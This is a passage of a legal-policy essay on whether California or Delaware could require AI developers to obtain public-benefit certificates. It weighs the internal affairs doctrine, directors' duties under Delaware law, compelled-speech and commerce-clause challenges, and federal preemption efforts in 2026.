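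The state tried again with two board diversity laws that also covered companies chartered elsewhere. A 2018 law required public companies with headquarters in California to have women on their boards, and a second law did the same for underrepresented communities. Perkins Coie's *California’s “Underrepresented Communities” Board Diversity Law Struck Down in Federal Court* recounts that California lost twice in state court and then in federal court over the second law. According to *Dormancy and Delaware*, the judges relied on equal protection, which limits how a state may classify people, and never had to decide the internal affairs question of whether California could regulate the boards of Delaware companies.

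A law requiring AI developers headquartered in California to have a board safety committee, as Fan and Nguyen propose for AI startups, would raise that undecided question without the equal protection problem. Its supporters could cite a 2024 decision of New York's highest court in a dispute over FanDuel, a betting company headquartered in New York and chartered in Scotland. The court applied Scots law, but it treated the doctrine as a presumption that a plaintiff can overcome by showing that the chartering state has minimal interest and New York a dominant one. FanDuel earned only 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from New York customers.

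California would struggle even under that test. OpenAI and Anthropic have much closer ties to California than to Delaware, but Delaware would hardly accept that it has only a minimal interest in the duties of its own companies' directors.

California also has reason to be careful about winning the power to make directors of Delaware companies put humanity first, because other states could then claim similar power. In 2025 Texas legislators proposed company law changes that would bind businesses with headquarters in Texas or shares traded on its new stock exchange, wherever they were chartered. They later amended the bills. With such power, Texas could require directors of companies based there to put stockholders first, and a developer could change its directors' duties by moving its headquarters.

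### Why charity law reaches further

The OpenAI Foundation also has a Delaware charter, and the internal affairs doctrine did not stop California from bargaining with it. An attorney general who questions a charity's directors is acting for the public they serve, so the dispute is not purely internal. California also has an interest in charitable property within its borders. The memorandum the California Attorney General's Office signed in 2025 records that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

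California can supervise the Foundation, but the memorandum leaves its directors' duties to Delaware law. Even OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to those duties. Delaware law therefore largely determines whether the Foundation's answers to California's questions are good enough.

The mission-only rule for safety decisions shows how a state can get around the doctrine by consent. Paragraph 8 records that OpenAI Group's Delaware charter contains the rule, rather than imposing it under California law. The rule's form is consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's company statute, which puts the board in charge of a company except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A San Francisco judge hearing a dispute over the rule would apply Delaware law to a Delaware charter, so neither state would intrude on the other.

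No court has tested the arrangement. A stockholder could argue that a charter cannot cancel the balancing duty in section 365. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) lets the charter limit the board's powers and that every investor bought shares on those terms. Delaware's attorney general accepted the rule in her agreement with the company, which is reassuring but does not bind a judge.

### A certificate in a shareholder suit

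Suppose the commission certifies a plan under which the company will run three more months of safety tests before each major release. The directors follow the plan, the company loses $5 billion in sales, and stockholders who own the $2 million of stock needed to sue take the directors to court. The certificate could help the directors in one of three ways.

A statute might treat directors who follow a certified plan as having met their duties. For a Delaware company, only Delaware could safely enact such a statute, and it would add little to the safe harbor in section 365. It could also do harm, because directors might cite a January certificate to defend a plan that had obviously failed by June.

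Certification could set a minimum, so that directors who did less than the certified plan required would breach their duties. This would change the law much more, because section 365 sets no minimum now. It is also the version that most clearly needs Delaware's consent.

The certificate could instead be evidence, which a judge would consider along with everything else. A Delaware court could consider a California certificate in this way without any change in the law. The certificate would help show that the directors had informed themselves about the mission, but it would not help a director with a conflict of interest, such as one who owned a rival company.

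### A refusal in a shareholder suit

A refusal to certify might matter more than a certificate. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* lost partly because their complaint left out the company's mission. A published refusal, with reasons, would give future plaintiffs evidence about that mission. If the minutes showed that the board had never discussed the refusal, a judge might doubt that the directors were informed.

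Directors who read the refusal and disagreed with it after taking advice would still have section 365's protection, so the board's lawyers would make sure the minutes recorded a long discussion. The effect would be modest, but the board would have to answer an outsider's criticism, which Delaware law does not require today.

If a refusal has legal force, however, directors who defy it could be personally liable. A charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness does not cover a knowing violation of law, and Delaware's courts treat deliberate lawbreaking as disloyal even when it is profitable. If the directors released a model after a valid order had forbidden it, and the company paid a $2.5 billion penalty like the one in Initiative 25-0033, stockholders could ask a court to make the directors repay the company. The balancing test would not protect the directors,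 because obeying the law is not one of the interests they may balance.

Directors who thought the order invalid would do better to challenge it in court before acting. They could make several constitutional arguments.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak, and a benefit plan is something the state requires a company to say. The closest recent ruling concerns two climate reporting laws that California passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them. Business groups sued in 2024.

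In a 2–1 decision on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the requirements that companies report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from the energy they buy (Scope 2), according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It held that the requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers (Scope 3) and climate risks probably violate the First Amendment.

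The reasoning bears directly on benefit plans. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the judges treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech, or speech about a company's business dealings, because they contain facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors. States have more freedom to regulate such speech. Scope 3 reports depend on what independent businesses do, which the court thought too remote from the company's own transactions. The risk reports require predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments. The Scope 3 and risk report requirements therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, and they failed.

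A benefit plan could contain all three kinds of material:

| Item in the plan | Nearest climate disclosure | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of free accounts, cost of serving them | Scopes 1 and 2 | Low |
| Patients' blood pressure at clinics that use the software | Scope 3 | Uncertain |
| How the company will benefit humanity or limit concentrations of power | Climate risk reports | High |

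This is awkward for supporters of certification, because the better measures of benefit concern other people's lives and so are further from the company's own operations. The comparison with Scope 3 is imperfect, though, because a developer that advertises its software as good for patients has chosen to make a claim about its own product, and states have long been able to ask for evidence of such claims. Requiring companies to substantiate the benefits they advertise would be safer than requiring them to describe their benefit to humanity.

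Approval adds a further risk, because if a commission rejected a plan over the company's idea of a good society, the company could argue that the state was forcing it to adopt an official opinion. xAI made a similar argument when it sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026. It said the law would make it retrain its Grok model to fit the state's preferred view of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

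The climate ruling is preliminary and decides only which rules California may enforce while the case continues. A lower court must still consider whether it can separate Scope 3 from the rest of SB 253. The dissenting judge would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that facts do not become commercial speech merely because investors find them useful. Companies had to act at once because, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), their first emissions reports were due the next day.

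### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. The Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE* failed on this ground. Under the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits.

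The Supreme Court has since become more tolerant. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers could not turn around in their pens. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The justices rejected a nearly automatic rule against state laws that have effects in other states, and the producers had conceded that the ban treated farmers inside and outside California alike.

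*Dormancy and Delaware* concludes that states now have much more room to regulate the governance of companies chartered elsewhere, as long as they treat all companies alike, and that even the Illinois law would survive today. The claim about Illinois probably goes too far, because six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep the *Pike* test in some form, and the majority distinguished the Illinois law as one that reached transactions with no connection to Illinois. California would not have that problem with developers headquartered in San Francisco.

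The ruling suggests that California could safely require the same certificate of every developer that sells to Californians, wherever it is based. A rule that covered only companies with out-of-state charters would invite a claim of discrimination. A levy on California revenue is easier to defend than a penalty on worldwide revenue.

Requiring permission to train a model would be the hardest to defend. Pork producers can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but a developer trains one model for all its customers, often in another state's data centres. If California refused permission, nobody in Ohio would get the model either. *Ross* doesn't forbid that result, but a court applying the *Pike* test would count it as a heavy burden on interstate commerce. xAI complained that Colorado's law could apply to any AI system that affected a single resident, wherever the company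 had built it, but the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

### Federal displacement in December 2026

Congress can override state law by statute (preemption), but as of early December 2026 it had passed no law that would stop a state from certifying AI developers. The Senate once rejected a broad ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

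President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes a memo in which the attorney general listed the grounds for such challenges, including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.

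An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts such an order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes. The DOJ task force can only sue and try to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already forbids the state's law.

Federal legal pressure can weaken a state's law without a court judgment. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit in April, and about three weeks later Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the challenged law, based on giving notice to consumers. A California commission with the power to stop AI development would be an obvious next target. The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress include a rule that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles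 Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). But the proposals would leave states free to enforce general fraud laws and to decide how they buy AI tools for their own use.

The main bill in Congress has become more favourable to the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft was then split into separate bills. The safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

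A benefit certificate based on outside audits could have fallen under the second area, even though its auditors would be checking benefits instead of risks. In November Trahan published a revised version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

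*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's bill with two newer, stricter ones. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would displace stronger state laws. None is close to passing, though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

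If a bill of this kind passed, courts would have to decide whether a state certificate of benefit was "stronger" than a federal safety rule. The comparison makes little sense, because the two would measure different things. A developer would probably argue that Congress had chosen which duties AI companies should bear and had left this one out. President Trump could veto a bill that left so much to the states, so the current situation, with no federal statute and a hostile Justice Department, could last for some time.

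### Three designs and their legal risks

A state could make certification part of its company law, require it of businesses that operate in the state, or offer it to companies that want it.

| Legal risk | Condition in Delaware's PBC statute | California rule for companies doing business there | Voluntary certificate that helps win state contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs doctrine | None | High if it governs directors' judgments, low if it governs conduct | Very low |
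| Compelled speech | Moderate, since companies choose the form | Low for figures, high for predictions and values | Low, if it concerns what the state is buying |
| Interstate commerce | Low | Moderate for sales, high for training | Low, because the state is a customer |
| Federal displacement | Low if it covers every PBC | The highest of the three | The lowest of the three |

Delaware has the strongest legal basis for requiring certification. PBCs there may now choose third-party certification, and the legislature could make it compulsory for those above a certain size. Delaware also reserves the right to change its company law for existing companies. The First Amendment would still apply, but a company that objected could give up the PBC form. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling also does not bind federal courts in Delaware.

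The obstacle is political. *Dormancy and Delaware* reports that more than 28 percent of Delaware's net revenue came from its chartering business by 2022, and that a council of company lawyers in effect decides how the state's company statute is amended. Legislators would worry that a tougher statute would drive companies to Nevada or Texas. The note finds no substantial evidence that companies are leaving Delaware in large numbers, but a state that depends on their fees may not want to risk losing them.

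A California rule for companies doing business there could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, and the state's voters could adopt it. The more power the rule gave the state, the greater its legal risk would be. A duty to publish the number of free accounts would probably survive in court. A duty to get approval for a statement about humanity would face a serious First Amendment challenge, and a power to stop training would face every objection in the table. California could reduce the risk by writing the parts separately, so that a court could strike down the approval power and leave the reporting duty in force.

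A voluntary certificate avoids most of these problems. When a state buys goods, the Supreme Court treats it as a participant in the market and lets it choose its suppliers, within limits. In 1986 the Court stopped Wisconsin from boycotting companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because Congress had already set the penalties. Under a 2013 ruling, a government cannot make recipients of its money adopt its opinions as their own. California would therefore do better to ask for evidence about the products it buys than for a statement of the company's philosophy.

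The size of the reward limits what certification can require. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue sells $200 million of services a year to California and earns a profit of 20 percent, or $40 million. It would accept a certificate that cost $10 million a year in audits. If the certificate also required free software for 500 clinics, at $60 million a year, the developer would lose money on the contracts and might give them up. A developer with few government customers would ignore the scheme.

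California could make a voluntary certificate last longer by offering the reward only to companies that write the certification duty into their Delaware charters. Investors would buy shares knowing about the duty, and the company could not drop it without a stockholder vote. The attorneys general obtained something close to this from OpenAI, but OpenAI needed them not to object, while Anthropic could turn down the contracts California offered.
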